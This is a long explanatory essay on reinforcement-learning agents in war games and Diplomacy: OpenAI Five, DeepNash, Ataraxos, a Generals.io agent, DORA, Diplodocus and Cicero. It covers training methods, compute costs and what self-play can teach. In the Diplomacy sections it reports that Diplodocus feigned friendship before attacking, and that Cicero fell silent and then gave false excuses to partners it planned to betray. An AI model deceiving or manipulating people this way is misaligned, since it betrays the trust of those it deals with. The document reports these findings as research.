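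The agent was probably easier to beat than the test suggests. The test lasted only four days, and nobody trained a program to search for the agent's weaknesses, which is how researchers found weaknesses in KataGo. The agent was also frozen, so it could not adapt to a strategy that beat it. OG's captain, Johan "N0tail" Sundstein, expected his team to win "very very reliably" if it could play fifty games, but OpenAI retired the agent without giving OG that chance.

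### How far scale explains the result

By the match with OG, training had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of computation over ten months. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a whole day. OpenAI's total covers only the processors that updated the network, which made up about 30 per cent of the running cost, and excludes the machines that ran the games and chose the actions. The agent had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2, while a person who played eight hours a day for thirty years would accumulate ten years of play.

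Berner and colleagues conclude that self-play RL "can achieve superhuman performance on a difficult task", and that scale was the key. The evidence for superhuman play is strong for the restricted game, although N0tail's prediction went untested. OpenAI Five also shows that human demonstrations are not always necessary for a long game with hidden information, though AlphaStar's results alone might have suggested that they were.

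More training turned an agent that lost to professionals into one that beat them, with the same algorithm and much the same reward. But every version that beat professionals had the shaped reward and the scripts, so the experiments don't show what scale could do without them. Rerun would have been a good opportunity to remove the shaping, since it took much less compute than the original.

Berner and colleagues also suggest that their methods can solve any continuous zero-sum game between two teams if hundreds of thousands of copies of the game can run in parallel. Even if they are right, most problems outside games don't meet that condition. OpenAI acknowledged in 2019 that so much experience can be impractical to collect without a simulator. However, it had used the same training system to teach a robot hand to turn a block, training the policy entirely in simulation before running it on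 a real hand.

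## Stratego and Generals.io: superhuman play from scratch on small budgets

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five needed the resources of large companies and some human guidance, which came from recorded games for AlphaStar and a hand-written reward for OpenAI Five. Researchers have since trained agents from scratch in two other war games with hidden information, the board game Stratego and the online game Generals.io. In each game, the latest agent beat the best human players after about a week of training on at most 16 graphics processors (GPUs), with the result of the game as its only reward.

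In Stratego, two players secretly arrange 40 pieces each on a ten-by-ten board, then take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both and usually remove the lower-ranked one. Capturing the enemy's flag wins. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible arrangements above 10³³. That is far too many for a program to reason about each one, as a poker program can with the 1,326 hands an opponent might hold in Texas hold'em.

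### DeepNash: a reward that stops the cycling

Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DeepMind's agent DeepNash. It learned from scratch by self-play and did not search ahead. To stop self-play from going round in circles, it used a method called regularised Nash dynamics, which changes the reward:

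modified reward = r − η ln[π(a)/π_ref(a)] + η ln[π′(b)/π′_ref(b)]

Here r is the game's own reward, π(a) is the probability with which the player chose its action a, and π_ref(a) is the probability a reference policy gives that action. The primed symbols are the same quantities for the opponent, who played b, and η sets the strength of the effect. A player loses reward for actions it takes more often than the reference policy does. The last term adds the amount the opponent loses to the player's reward, which keeps the game zero-sum.

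Matching pennies shows how this works. Each player shows heads or tails, and the first player wins if the coins match. At the equilibrium both play heads half the time, but ordinary self-play circles around that point. Suppose η is 0.5, and the reference policies play heads 90 per cent of the time for the first player and 50 per cent for the second. With the modified reward, learning settles at 62 per cent heads for the first player and 28 for the second. These policies are a compromise between the game and the reference, not yet the equilibrium, so the method makes them the new reference and starts again. The next rounds settle at 43 and 41 per cent, then 45 and 51, then 49 and 52, still circling the equilibrium but getting closer each time.

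AlphaStar's KL penalty also pulled the agent towards a reference policy, but that policy was trained to imitate human players and so carried a great deal of information about StarCraft. After the first round, DeepNash's reference is its own earlier policy, which it learned entirely through self-play.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 games (84 per cent) against people on Gravon, an online Stratego site, in April 2022. DeepMind (2022) reported that this put it in the site's all-time top three. DeepNash had some human help, as its designers added hand-made rules that adjusted its choices during matches, and Vincent de Boer, a former world champion, co-authored the paper.

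Sokota and colleagues think the 84 per cent win rate overstates DeepNash's strength. By 2022 most strong players had left Gravon, whose final ranking for the year lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for its weaknesses. Sokota's team is hardly neutral, since it built the rival that replaced DeepNash, but a later test supports its criticism. At the 2023 world championship DeepNash won 19 of 28 demonstration games and lost to most of the highest-ranked players who played it.

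### Ataraxos: three networks and a fading pull towards randomness

The rival, Ataraxos, consists of three transformers, the kind of neural network used in language models. A setup network places the 40 pieces one at a time. A move network chooses a piece and a destination, and estimates the chances of a win, a loss and a draw. These two networks started from random parameters and learned together through self-play. A belief network then learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from self-play games in which the identity of every piece was recorded. Together, the three networks have about 84 million parameters, roughly half as many as OpenAI Five.

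The learning rule for moves is PPO with two penalties. Training raises this quantity:

PPO term − 0.1 × KL(new, old) − α × KL(new, random)

The first penalty keeps the new policy close to the one that played the latest games. The second pulls it towards a policy that picks a movable piece at random and moves it at random. The strength of this pull is α = 0.05/t^0.3, where t counts rounds of training, so α falls from 0.05 to about 0.006 after 1,000 rounds and about 0.002 after some 42,000, when the run ends. Meanwhile the learning rate, which scales every update, falls to a twentieth of its starting value.

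Early in training, Ataraxos takes big steps, and a strong pull toward its reference damps the cycles that big steps would cause. Later it takes small steps, which need less damping, and the pull becomes too weak to distort its play much. Ataraxos gradually weakens the pull toward a fixed reference, whereas DeepNash kept moving its reference. When Sokota and colleagues weakened the pull too fast, the agent improved quickly at first, then became predictable, often easy to exploit, and largely unable to learn more.

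### Search when most of the board is hidden

AlphaZero's search starts from the actual position, which a Stratego player does not know. Ataraxos samples possible identities for the hidden pieces from its belief network instead. For each legal move it plays these imagined games forward to a depth of 40 moves, with the move network acting for both sides. About a thousand such continuations give every legal move an average value q, on a scale from −1 to +1. Ataraxos then picks a move at random, with probabilities proportional to

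[e^q × ρ^0.002 × π^0.02]^(1/0.022)

where π is the move network's probability for the move and ρ is the random policy's. Suppose there are two legal moves with equal ρ, the network gives them 60 and 40 per cent, and the search values them at 0.10 and 0.12. The second move's probability rises from 40 to 63 per cent. If the search had valued it at 0.20, its probability would rise to 98 per cent. Close decisions stay unpredictable, as they must in a game of bluff, while the agent almost always avoids a clear mistake.

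Search raised Ataraxos's Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218, a much smaller gain than the more than 2,000 points it added for AlphaGo Zero in Go. The comparison is rough, because luck and bluffing compress rating gaps in Stratego. When the researchers removed the π term, the rating fell to 1,733, far below the network's rating without search. The search had started to exploit quirks of the move network, which stood in for the opponent, and real opponents don't share those quirks.

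In Barrage Stratego, a faster variant of the game, the network without search beat three of the four top-ranked players in series of 50 games each. This is further evidence that most of the strength came from self-play.

### The match with Niemeijer

Pim Niemeijer has won four Stratego world championships and spent over 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Niemeijer over three weeks, winning 15, drawing four and losing one. At that year's world championship, it won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

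The conditions favoured Niemeijer. Sokota and colleagues said in advance that Ataraxos would not adapt, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it again in the next game, and they paid him $100 for every win. AlphaStar's anonymous ladder games did not test whether an opponent could do this. Twenty games against one person are still a less demanding test than play against the programs that were trained to attack KataGo and beat it.

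Players who studied Ataraxos's games noticed habits it would not have learned from people. It often hides its flag in a back corner, which people consider hard to defend. It also tries some bluffs that people think are far too risky and avoids others that they use freely.

Ataraxos comes close to AlphaZero under the strictest meaning of reinforcement learning "alone". It trained without human games, a shaped reward or a curriculum. However, it had an exact simulator, a search procedure and detailed, hand-designed inputs, which record, for example, whether each piece has ever threatened, fled from or protected another. The designers also called training games a draw after 100 moves without a battle, although the match allowed 200. Training went better with the shorter limit, perhaps because it discouraged stalling.

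### Generals.io with the result as the only reward

Generals.io has simpler pieces and a faster pace than Stratego. Each player starts with one base on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells and sees only the cells they own and those next to them. Bases and captured castles produce a soldier every second turn, and each ordinary cell a player owns produces one every 50 turns. When two armies meet, the larger survives but loses as many soldiers as the smaller had. Both players move at the same time, every half second, and a player wins by capturing the enemy's base. A public scoreboard shows how much land and how many soldiers each side has, but not where they are.

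Straka and colleagues trained a transformer with 15.35 million parameters from random initial weights. The reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the current version of the agent always played both sides, with no pool of past opponents and no league. Training took seven days on four GPUs. They did not discount the reward. In his account of the project, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (2026), Straka explains that discounting makes a losing agent stall, because a later defeat carries a smaller penalty, and makes a winning agent take needless risks to finish sooner.

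They then ran the same frozen version on the public ladder for two months. It came first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games (82.5 per cent). During this period and shortly afterwards, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The longer series is better evidence, both because of its size and because the opponent, who plays as Mithraaaa and whom the community regards as the best player ever, knew it was a bot and had 256 games in which to find a trick that worked. The shorter series is less conclusive, since a player of equal strength would have about a 3 per cent chance of winning at least 32 of the 50 games. By the time of Straka's account, the agent had fallen to second on the ladder. Straka's team has published its code.

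The agent seems to have developed something like Ataraxos's belief network internally, although it has no separate network for this purpose. One of its attention heads, which determine what parts of the input the network draws on, tends to focus on the hidden enemy base. After the two sides have met, but before the agent has seen the base, this head's attention peaks on the correct three-by-three block of cells in 32 per cent of turns, compared with 1.6 per cent for random guesses. It peaks on that block or one next to it in 79 per cent of turns, compared with 12 per cent for random guesses. This fits the argument that an agent needs knowledge of its world to succeed in it, although Straka and colleagues have not shown that the agent's moves depend on this head.

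### What the ablations found

Ablations, which remove or change one ingredient to measure its contribution, showed that two techniques that add little computation helped the Generals.io agent. The first was to play on the ladder with a running average of the network's parameters, with each round contributing a thousandth of the new average. From round 4,000 onwards, the averaged network beat the latest one at every checkpoint, by a mean of 65 Elo points and by 32 near the end. The second was to learn only from the quarter of decisions whose results differed most from the value function's predictions. Many games are effectively decided long before they end, and the agent learns very little from the remaining moves. Skipping them doubled the number of training rounds in a day. Sokota's team had already used both techniques in Stratego, and neither contains knowledge of a particular game.

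The ablation of the reward bears more directly on the question of human guidance. It has a history, because Straka and Schmid had built an earlier Generals.io agent that used nearly every kind of help available. They trained it first to imitate 16,320 games by strong players, which put it among the top 150 on the ladder. Self-play took it into the top 100 but taught it a single, very aggressive style that patient defenders could beat. The aggression won often enough that training kept reinforcing it, much as early success with ground troops kept AlphaStar from learning to use aircraft. Straka and Schmid got the agent out of this rut with a small pool of past versions to play against and a shaped reward:

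shaped reward = reward + φ(next situation) − φ(current situation)

The function φ is high when the agent has more land, soldiers and castles than its opponent. Taking a castle earns a bonus, losing it again brings an equal penalty, and φ is zero at the end of the game. Over a whole game, the bonuses and penalties therefore add up to a fixed sum that depends only on where the agent started, so they don't change which policy is best. OpenAI's list of reward values for Dota 2 had no such guarantee. Even with that guarantee, a limited training run may never find the best policy. Agents trained with different weights on land, soldiers and castles played in visibly different ways.

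The first agent reached the top 25 with the help of human games, shaping and a pool. The second agent did far better without any of them. According to Straka, the first agent needed all three because it had too little practice. Its simulator ran about 3,500 turns a second, and Straka's explanation is that a much faster one made the extra help unnecessary. That is plausible, but the second agent also had a different network and several other improvements, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of practice.

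In a controlled test, Straka and colleagues trained four agents with the shaped reward and four without, on one GPU each. The shaped agents led by an average of 150 Elo points after one day and 90 after two. The final agent, which trained without shaping, had roughly ten times as much play as these agents. Nobody has run the shaped version for that long, so it is unclear whether the gap would close completely. In this game, shaping saves time but is not needed for superhuman play.

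### Does the curriculum still count as "alone"?

Training still relied on one form of help, a curriculum that moved the two bases closer together. In a real game the bases are at least 17 steps apart, and training did not get going at that distance. As a crude estimate, a random player that had to choose the right one of four directions at every step would cover four cells about once in 256 tries, but 17 cells about once in 17 billion.

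Straka and colleagues therefore started with the bases 2 to 6 cells apart. They increased the distance in four further stages, to 4–8, 6–13, 11–17 and 17–28 cells. The agent advanced to the next stage when it won at least 60 per cent of 512 test games against an opponent that moved at random.

Strictly defined, this was not reinforcement learning alone, because people chose which situations the agent would learn from and in what order. They also knew why it was failing. An agent given only the rules and a result could not have worked out that it should practise with the bases closer together. Outside a simulator, people can seldom rearrange the world to make the goal easier for a beginner to reach.

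However, the schedule contains very little information, only five ranges of distance and a pass mark. It gives no examples of good moves and no hints about when to expand, defend or take a castle, and the test opponent has no skill for the agent to learn from. The last stage is the real game with the real reward. Like the weakened Roshan in OpenAI's training games, the schedule makes early success easier, after which the agent has to discover for itself how to play well. It seems fair to say that the Generals.io agent learned its strategy from reward alone, but needed people to get it started.

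Ataraxos learned without a curriculum, playing on the full Stratego board from the first round. Whether an agent needs a curriculum therefore depends on how often random play wins by chance, and such wins can be common enough even in a game with hidden information.

### Why the cost fell

| Agent | Processors | Length of final run |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 384 TPUs | 44 days |
| DeepNash | 1,024 TPU nodes | 2 to 3 months |
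| Ataraxos | 16 GPUs, then 4 for the belief network | 7 days, then 4 days |
| Generals.io agent | 4 GPUs | 7 days |

Sokota and colleagues estimate that, at 2025 prices, Ataraxos's final training run would cost under $8,000 and DeepNash's would cost $3 million to $4.5 million. The DeepNash estimate rests partly on the recollection of one of DeepNash's authors. Both estimates leave out earlier experiments, which can easily use more computing power than the final run.

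Faster simulators account for part of the fall in cost. In older systems, the chips that trained the network waited for data while CPUs ran the game. Both new teams moved the game onto the GPU. For Generals.io, Straka and colleagues compared the old and new simulators on the same CPUs and found the new one 78 times faster, running 684,000 turns a second instead of 8,800. Moving it to a single GPU made it about 60 times faster again.

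Ataraxos also trained on fewer games, 163 million compared with DeepNash's 5.5 billion. This accounts for a factor of about 30 in the roughly 500-fold drop in cost. The remaining factor of about 15 comes from a lower computing cost per game, through faster code, smaller networks or better chips.

The algorithms also became simpler. AlphaStar's league trained twelve agents at once, nine of them exploiters. The Generals.io team trained one policy against itself, using PPO and a small bonus for varied choices. The Generals.io team and the newer Stratego team both used transformers instead of the convolutional networks in DeepNash and the first Generals.io agent. Transformers probably helped, but neither team published an experiment that isolates their effect.

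The recipe also transferred from Stratego to Generals.io with little adjustment. Straka's team adapted its network from Ataraxos and reused that system's parameter averaging, decision filtering, and even its limit of 0.267 on the size of each update. The reused limit may be the most encouraging detail in either project for a claim about general methods, since a setting tuned for Stratego had no obvious reason to work in a game with simultaneous moves and growing armies.

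### How far this revises the lesson of 2019

Agents learned to play Stratego and Generals.io, both long war games with hidden information, without human games, a shaped reward or an enormous budget. AlphaStar had made human games look necessary for such a game, and OpenAI Five had suggested that a shaped reward and an enormous budget could replace them. Self-play games of Generals.io last about 730 turns on average, and the agent could learn from the final result alone.

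These results also make DeepMind's 2019 test of StarCraft II without human data look small. That agent trained for 10¹⁰ steps and failed to match even the Very Easy bot. Ataraxos trained for 2.1 × 10¹¹ steps, about twenty times as many, in a week on 16 GPUs. Steps in different games are not equivalent, but DeepMind's failure is now weaker evidence that StarCraft II cannot be learned from scratch.

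These results do not show that the same method would now work for StarCraft II. A Generals.io agent chooses among fewer than 5,000 actions each turn, compared with up to 10²⁶ for AlphaStar. Generals.io has only one kind of soldier, and in Stratego every piece is on the board from the start. Neither game requires a player to construct the right buildings in the right order to unlock useful units, the task that gave StarCraft agents the most trouble. Moving the bases closer together would help a novice agent discover early attacks, but it would not teach the agent to produce aircraft.

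Speed is another obstacle. Ataraxos trained on roughly 340,000 steps a second, while each AlphaStar agent trained on about 50,000, even with 16,000 copies of StarCraft II running for it. Unlike StarCraft II, Stratego and Generals.io have rules short enough for a small team to rewrite for a GPU and check exactly. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to strategic problems for which someone can build a fast and accurate simulator.

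Both war games are also two-player and zero-sum, where the theory of self-play is strongest. Sokota's team has also applied the method to two games outside this class. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, it set new records with two to five players, after training each network on a single GPU for two days or less. In *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game that pits one player against a team of two, it beat the best earlier programs. But every partner in the Hanabi tests was another copy of Ataraxos, and the *dou dizhu* tests involved only programs, so neither result shows how well such an agent would cooperate with people.

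## Diplomacy: self-play from scratch did not fit human partners

Copies of Ataraxos cooperate well with one another, but results from the board game Diplomacy suggest that an agent that works well with its own copies can still be a poor partner for people. In 2021, researchers at Facebook (now Meta) trained an agent called DORA from scratch, and it beat top human players in a two-player version of the game. In the full seven-player game, where players need allies, DORA was only about average in a tournament with people. The same lab got much better results from agents trained to stay close to human play.

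### How the game works

Each player runs one of seven European powers in the years before the First World War. The map has 75 locations, 34 of which are supply centres. Players start with three or four units each, and the first to control 18 supply centres wins. Every turn, the players write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. A unit can stay put, move to a neighbouring location, carry an army across water, or support another unit.

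All units are equally strong, so an attacker needs more support than the defender has. Players can support one another's units, and it is very hard to win without such help, although only one player can win. The support has to match the move exactly, so if France supports a German move into Belgium and Germany attacks Holland instead, the French order achieves nothing.

A player may control up to 17 units, each with an average of 26 legal orders. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced DORA, reports that a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions a turn. DORA plays the "no-press" form of the game, in which players can communicate only through their moves. In the full-press form, players negotiate in private before each turn, and their promises are not binding.

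If the game ends in a draw, each player's score is the square of their number of supply centres, divided by the sum of all the players' squares. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would get about 66, 23 and 11 per cent. The scores always add to 100 per cent, so seven equally good players would average 14.3 per cent each.

### Why self-play loses its guarantee

In a two-player zero-sum game, all Nash equilibria give a player the same expected result, so an agent that has learned one equilibrium loses nothing against an opponent who has learned another. Self-play needs no human games because any equilibrium it reaches guarantees that result.

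The scores in seven-player Diplomacy also have a fixed total, but two players can both gain at the expense of a third. Suppose France and Germany can capture either Belgium or Holland, provided they both choose the same target. Either shared choice is an equilibrium, and self-play settles on one of them, perhaps because of chance events early in training. If it settles on Holland and human players usually choose Belgium, the agent will play its part of an equilibrium but gain nothing. With ten independent choices of this kind, an agent that settled each one at random would match all the human customs about once in a thousand training runs.

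Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, point out that even unlimited computing power would not solve this problem, because self-play contains no information about which customs people use. For example, agents that learn to communicate by talking only to one another would almost certainly not end up speaking English. They also cite earlier studies in which simple forms of self-play produced poor partners for people in Hanabi, the cooperative card game that Ataraxos later played with copies of itself.

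The number of players explains only part of self-play's difficulty with Diplomacy. Self-play reached superhuman strength in six-player poker, which gives players few chances to cooperate. OpenAI Five's teammates were copies of one network with almost the same information, so the team could act much like a single player.

### How DORA learned

DORA had no shaped reward. Its training resembles AlphaZero's, but AlphaZero's search assumes that players take turns. On each turn of a self-play game, DORA instead does the following:

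1. **Propose.** A policy network samples 250 actions for each player, where an action is a full set of orders, and keeps the 50 most likely.
2. **Solve the one-turn game.** With two players, there are 2,500 combinations of these actions. A simulator works out the position that each combination leads to, and a value network estimates its worth. DORA then plays this one-turn game against itself 256 times, shifting towards actions that would have done better in earlier rounds. The average of its choices approximates an equilibrium.
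3. **Look for something better.** DORA makes about a thousand variations on its best actions by changing the orders of units near one randomly chosen place on the map. If one of the variations does clearly better against the equilibrium, DORA adds it to the candidates and solves the game again.
4. **Play and learn.** DORA usually plays according to the equilibrium and sometimes tries a random candidate. It trains the policy network to propose the equilibrium actions and the value network to predict the equilibrium's value.

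The third step deals with the exploration problem. In one game, an earlier version of the agent, playing France, left an army deep in Austrian territory. Only two of Austria's more than four million legal actions would drive the army back and destroy it. The agent had not considered either of them, but human players soon spotted the danger. The final version of DORA finds the Austrian reply without extra search.

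Bakhtin and colleagues measured how much this step contributed. Without it, the agent's Elo rating was 927. Searching for better actions at random raised the rating to 956, and searching by changing the orders of neighbouring units raised it to 1,023. The designers therefore contributed an idea about the game, that nearby units need to work together. They also tested the network design separately, which the Stratego and Generals.io teams did not do. Replacing a network built around the map's layout with a small transformer raised the rating from 898 to 1,041, and the transformer had a fifth as many parameters.

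### Superhuman with two players

The two-player version, France against Austria, keeps the full map and nearly all the rules but removes the need for allies. Five leading players, including the top-ranked player on the site webDiplomacy, played 26 games against DORA after practising against it as much as they wanted. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73 per cent as France, the harder side. Correcting for lucky choices lowers its overall score from 87 to 78 per cent. This is good evidence of superhuman play. DORA trained for about a week on 192 GPUs.

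A program trained specifically to exploit DORA still won 90.5 per cent of its games against it, or 85.8 per cent when DORA also searched for extra actions during play. DORA's method is proven to converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but the proof assumes that it considers every legal action and visits every position infinitely often, which no practical training run comes close to doing.

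### One against six

For the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues trained another DORA from scratch and compared it with two agents built on data from human games. DipNet imitates human players, and SearchBot adds a one-turn search to imitation. In each test, one agent played against six copies of another.

| One agent | Six copies of | Average score of the one |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
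| DipNet | DORA | 0.0% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

SearchBot scored almost nothing against six copies of DORA, which suggests that DORA was not simply a weak player. Yet DORA scored below an equal share against six copies of SearchBot. The most informative scores are those between the two DORA runs, because they used the same learning method and differed only in their random starting points. An agent from either run did badly among copies of the other. This fits the idea that each run had settled on its own conventions, and that an agent that did not share them could not find allies.

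DORA's score of 22.8 per cent among DipNets was above an equal share, but an imitation agent with the same kind of network and no RL scored 23.4 per cent against the same opponents.

Starting from human play helped, but more self-play reduced the benefit. The team started another agent from networks trained on human games, and had it choose among human-like candidate actions throughout its training games. It scored 36.3 per cent against six SearchBots after 50,000 updates, but 28.4 per cent after 300,000.

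### Diplodocus: a pull towards human play

The 2022 agent, Diplodocus, uses a KL penalty to prevent this drift. On each turn, it assumes that every player tries to maximise

expected score − λ × KL(player's policy, human policy)

The human policy comes from imitation learning and stays fixed, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For a single decision, if the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best policy has a simple form:

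probability of an action ∝ human probability × e^(value / λ)

Suppose people choose action A 90 per cent of the time and action B 10 per cent, but A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. With λ = 1, A gets a weight of 0.9 and B gets 0.1 × e ≈ 0.27, so the probability of B is 0.27/1.17, or about 0.23. With λ = 0.1, B's weight is 0.1 × e¹⁰ ≈ 2,203, and its probability rises above 0.99. A lighter penalty therefore lets the agent correct people's mistakes instead of copying them.

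If A and B are worth the same, the exponential factors cancel and the agent copies the human 90–10 split, whatever λ is. It should copy humans on conventions such as the choice between Belgium and Holland, which matters only because the partner has to make the same choice. The KL penalty keeps the Diplomacy agent compatible with its partners, whereas AlphaStar's mainly helped it explore.

Diplodocus predicts the other players with varying degrees of human-likeness by drawing λ, the weight on staying close to human play, at random from values between 0.0001 and 0.1. For its own move it uses 0.0001, except on the first turn. It therefore predicts fairly human behaviour from others while playing almost entirely for its own score.

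Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that one player was a program but not which one. The ranks below cover the 43 participants, including the programs, that played at least five games.

| Participant | Average score | Games | Rank by Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
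| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 50 | 1 |
| Best-ranked human | 25% | 13 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 50 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 50 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 50 | 32 |

("High" and "Low" refer to the strength of the penalty during training. BRBot is a comparison agent trained among imitations of people.)

The averages for Diplodocus have a standard error of four percentage points, so the tournament doesn't show that Diplodocus is better than the best people. A contractor also mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games early. But the 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three standard errors, and the gap was similar in tests among programs, where the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28 and 29 per cent and DORA scored 13 per cent. An agent that started from human play but trained without the penalty scored only 15 per cent in those tests, so, as with AlphaStar, starting from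 human play mattered less than being kept close to it throughout training.

Despite that pull, Diplodocus used unfamiliar strategies. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Meta's next agent, describes its games in Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results in AI. Playing Germany, traditionally a land power, it built mostly ships, and most people playing France took this to mean it was no threat to them. In another game, it moved into Zijlstra's territory, then repeatedly ordered its units to support his for no tactical reason. He took this as an offer of friendship and lowered his guard. Diplodocus, which had apparently learned to exploit the way people signal cooperation, then attacked him.

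### Cicero: negotiating in English

Later in 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, which played full-press Diplomacy with people who had not been told that a program was in their game. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that its average score was 25.8 per cent over 40 games in an online league, compared with 12.4 per cent for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game. It exchanged an average of 292 messages a game, and no in-game message suggested that anyone thought it was a program.

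Cicero relied heavily on human data. Its 2.7-billion-parameter language model learned from internet text and then from 12.9 million messages in 40,408 human games. A planning system used the board and the conversation to predict what each player would do, then chose a move for Cicero and a move to propose to the other player. The language model turned this plan into a message, and filters removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or revealed too much.

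RL trained the part of Cicero that judges positions, through self-play with a penalty for straying from human play. Those games contained no conversations, because simulating them would have taken too much computation. Cicero therefore learned to write messages by imitating human ones and used planning to decide what its messages should be about, rather than learning to negotiate by trial and error.

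The design made Cicero largely honest about its next moves, but it also produced an evasion that nobody had programmed. According to Zijlstra, when Cicero planned to attack a partner, the filters rejected every honest message as harmful to its plan, so it stopped writing. If its plans still involved working with that player afterwards, it often apologised for not having seen their message in time, and players often believed this the first time. It probably learned the excuse from its training data, in which people said the same thing after a silence.

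Later experiments suggest that conversation contributed little to Cicero's results. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran about two dozen games between Cicero and people, and concluded that it won through strategy but was poor at deception and persuasion. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) reports that preventing Cicero from sending messages, or allowing only basic ones, did not significantly change its score. The case for human data still holds, because Cicero's planning also relied on predictions learned from human games.

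### Language models at the table

General-purpose language models can now play full-press Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had various models each play 20 games as France against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Larger models did better on average, and OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model Kimi-K2 scored highest. But the game engine rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders as invalid.

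Small models often did not move their units. When the researchers rewrote the prompt to demand constant attacks, Devstral-Small went from winning three in ten games as France to winning nine in ten. This suggests the model already had some of the necessary skill but needed strategic advice from people to use it.

RL can also improve such models, though not reliably. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model, for about $30,000. They shaped the reward heavily, giving 1 point for each supply centre gained, a bonus for staying above the starting number, and 0.02 for each message sent during a movement phase. They did not use a KL penalty to keep the model close to its original behaviour. They analysed two runs of 3,200 games each, and the model improved in only one.

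These agents learned English from human text, so they begin with many of the conventions that DORA lacked. They still don't negotiate exactly as people do. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compared the tactics of models and people, and found that further training could make the models' tactics more human-like. Duffy's and Yan's teams both used models from 2025, and the best models of late 2026 would probably play much better. Neither team tested its models against human players, so their scores can't be compared with Cicero's.

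### Could an agent learn the conventions from experience?

A defender of RL can reply that DORA failed with people because it had never trained with them. The argument that *Reward is enough* makes about language implies that an agent would have an incentive to learn the customs of human allies if its score depended on them.

BRBot's results support this reply. BRBot trained with six other players that imitated people, and it maximised only its own score, with no penalty for playing unlike a human. It averaged 23 per cent in the tournament, ten points more than DORA. Reward was apparently enough to make an agent fit in with human-like partners once it could practise with them. However, Meta had built those partners from human games, so the information about human customs still came from human data, through the other players instead of a penalty.

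An agent could practice with real people instead of learning from recordings, but this would be slow. In the league where Cicero played, a game took up to two hours. Meta's collection of recorded human games, with and without conversation, contains 125,261 games. Playing that many one after another, at two hours each, would take almost 29 years, and each game would need six people. An agent could play many games at once, but it would then need thousands of willing partners, many of whom would have to play with a beginner.

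Agents might also learn forms of cooperation that work with almost anyone. Dharna and colleagues describe experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains in any single round by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate. Agents that learned independently kept betraying each other. Agents trained with a method called LOLA, which takes account of how their actions will change what the opponent learns, discovered tit-for-tat without human examples. They cooperated at first and betrayed only a partner who had betrayed them. Agents trained with a later method, M-FOS, discovered extortion, a strategy that pressures the other player into accepting a worse deal, so learning to influence a partner does not necessarily make an agent a good partner.

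An agent can discover reciprocity from reward because reciprocity improves its results in many different groups, but it cannot work out from the rules alone whether its allies prefer Belgium or Holland. It could deal with this by training with many different partners and learning to adapt quickly, or by avoiding plans that depend on an arbitrary choice. Bakhtin and colleagues note that studies from 2020 and 2021 had some success in training agents to cooperate with people without using human data, but only in simplified settings. None had matched human players in a large cooperative game.

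USC Viterbi reports that people lied to Cicero more often once they recognised it as an AI. An agent could learn how people treat a machine by playing with them, but not from records of games between people.

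## Whether success in war games is evidence about general AI

A win in a war game is evidence about general AI only to the extent that the skills behind it would work elsewhere. People who watched AlphaStar's games in 2019 disagreed about what those skills were. Some thought training had begun to produce strategic reasoning, and others saw a quick player with habits it did not understand. Forecasters also had to use evidence from agents that learn from ten-minute games to make estimates about work whose results take months or years to appear. Military researchers have tested transfer more directly by training agents in combat simulators and then letting some of them fly real aircraft.

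### The dispute over causal reasoning

*AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress*, a forum essay by the pseudonymous writer orthonormal, made the sceptical case. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, summarised it in November 2019, shortly after DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster level in the full game.

A person planning an attack can think, "If I do this, they could do that, so I had better do something else." According to orthonormal, AlphaStar's training produced similar results without any such reasoning. If attack X loses to defence Y, some agent in the league has to find Y by chance and beat X with it many times before a better attack replaces X. Repeating this for every move and countermove that people consider could take more computing power than even DeepMind had available. The agents therefore had a few solid openings,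 which they carried out superbly, but no decent answer to strategies that had never appeared in the league.

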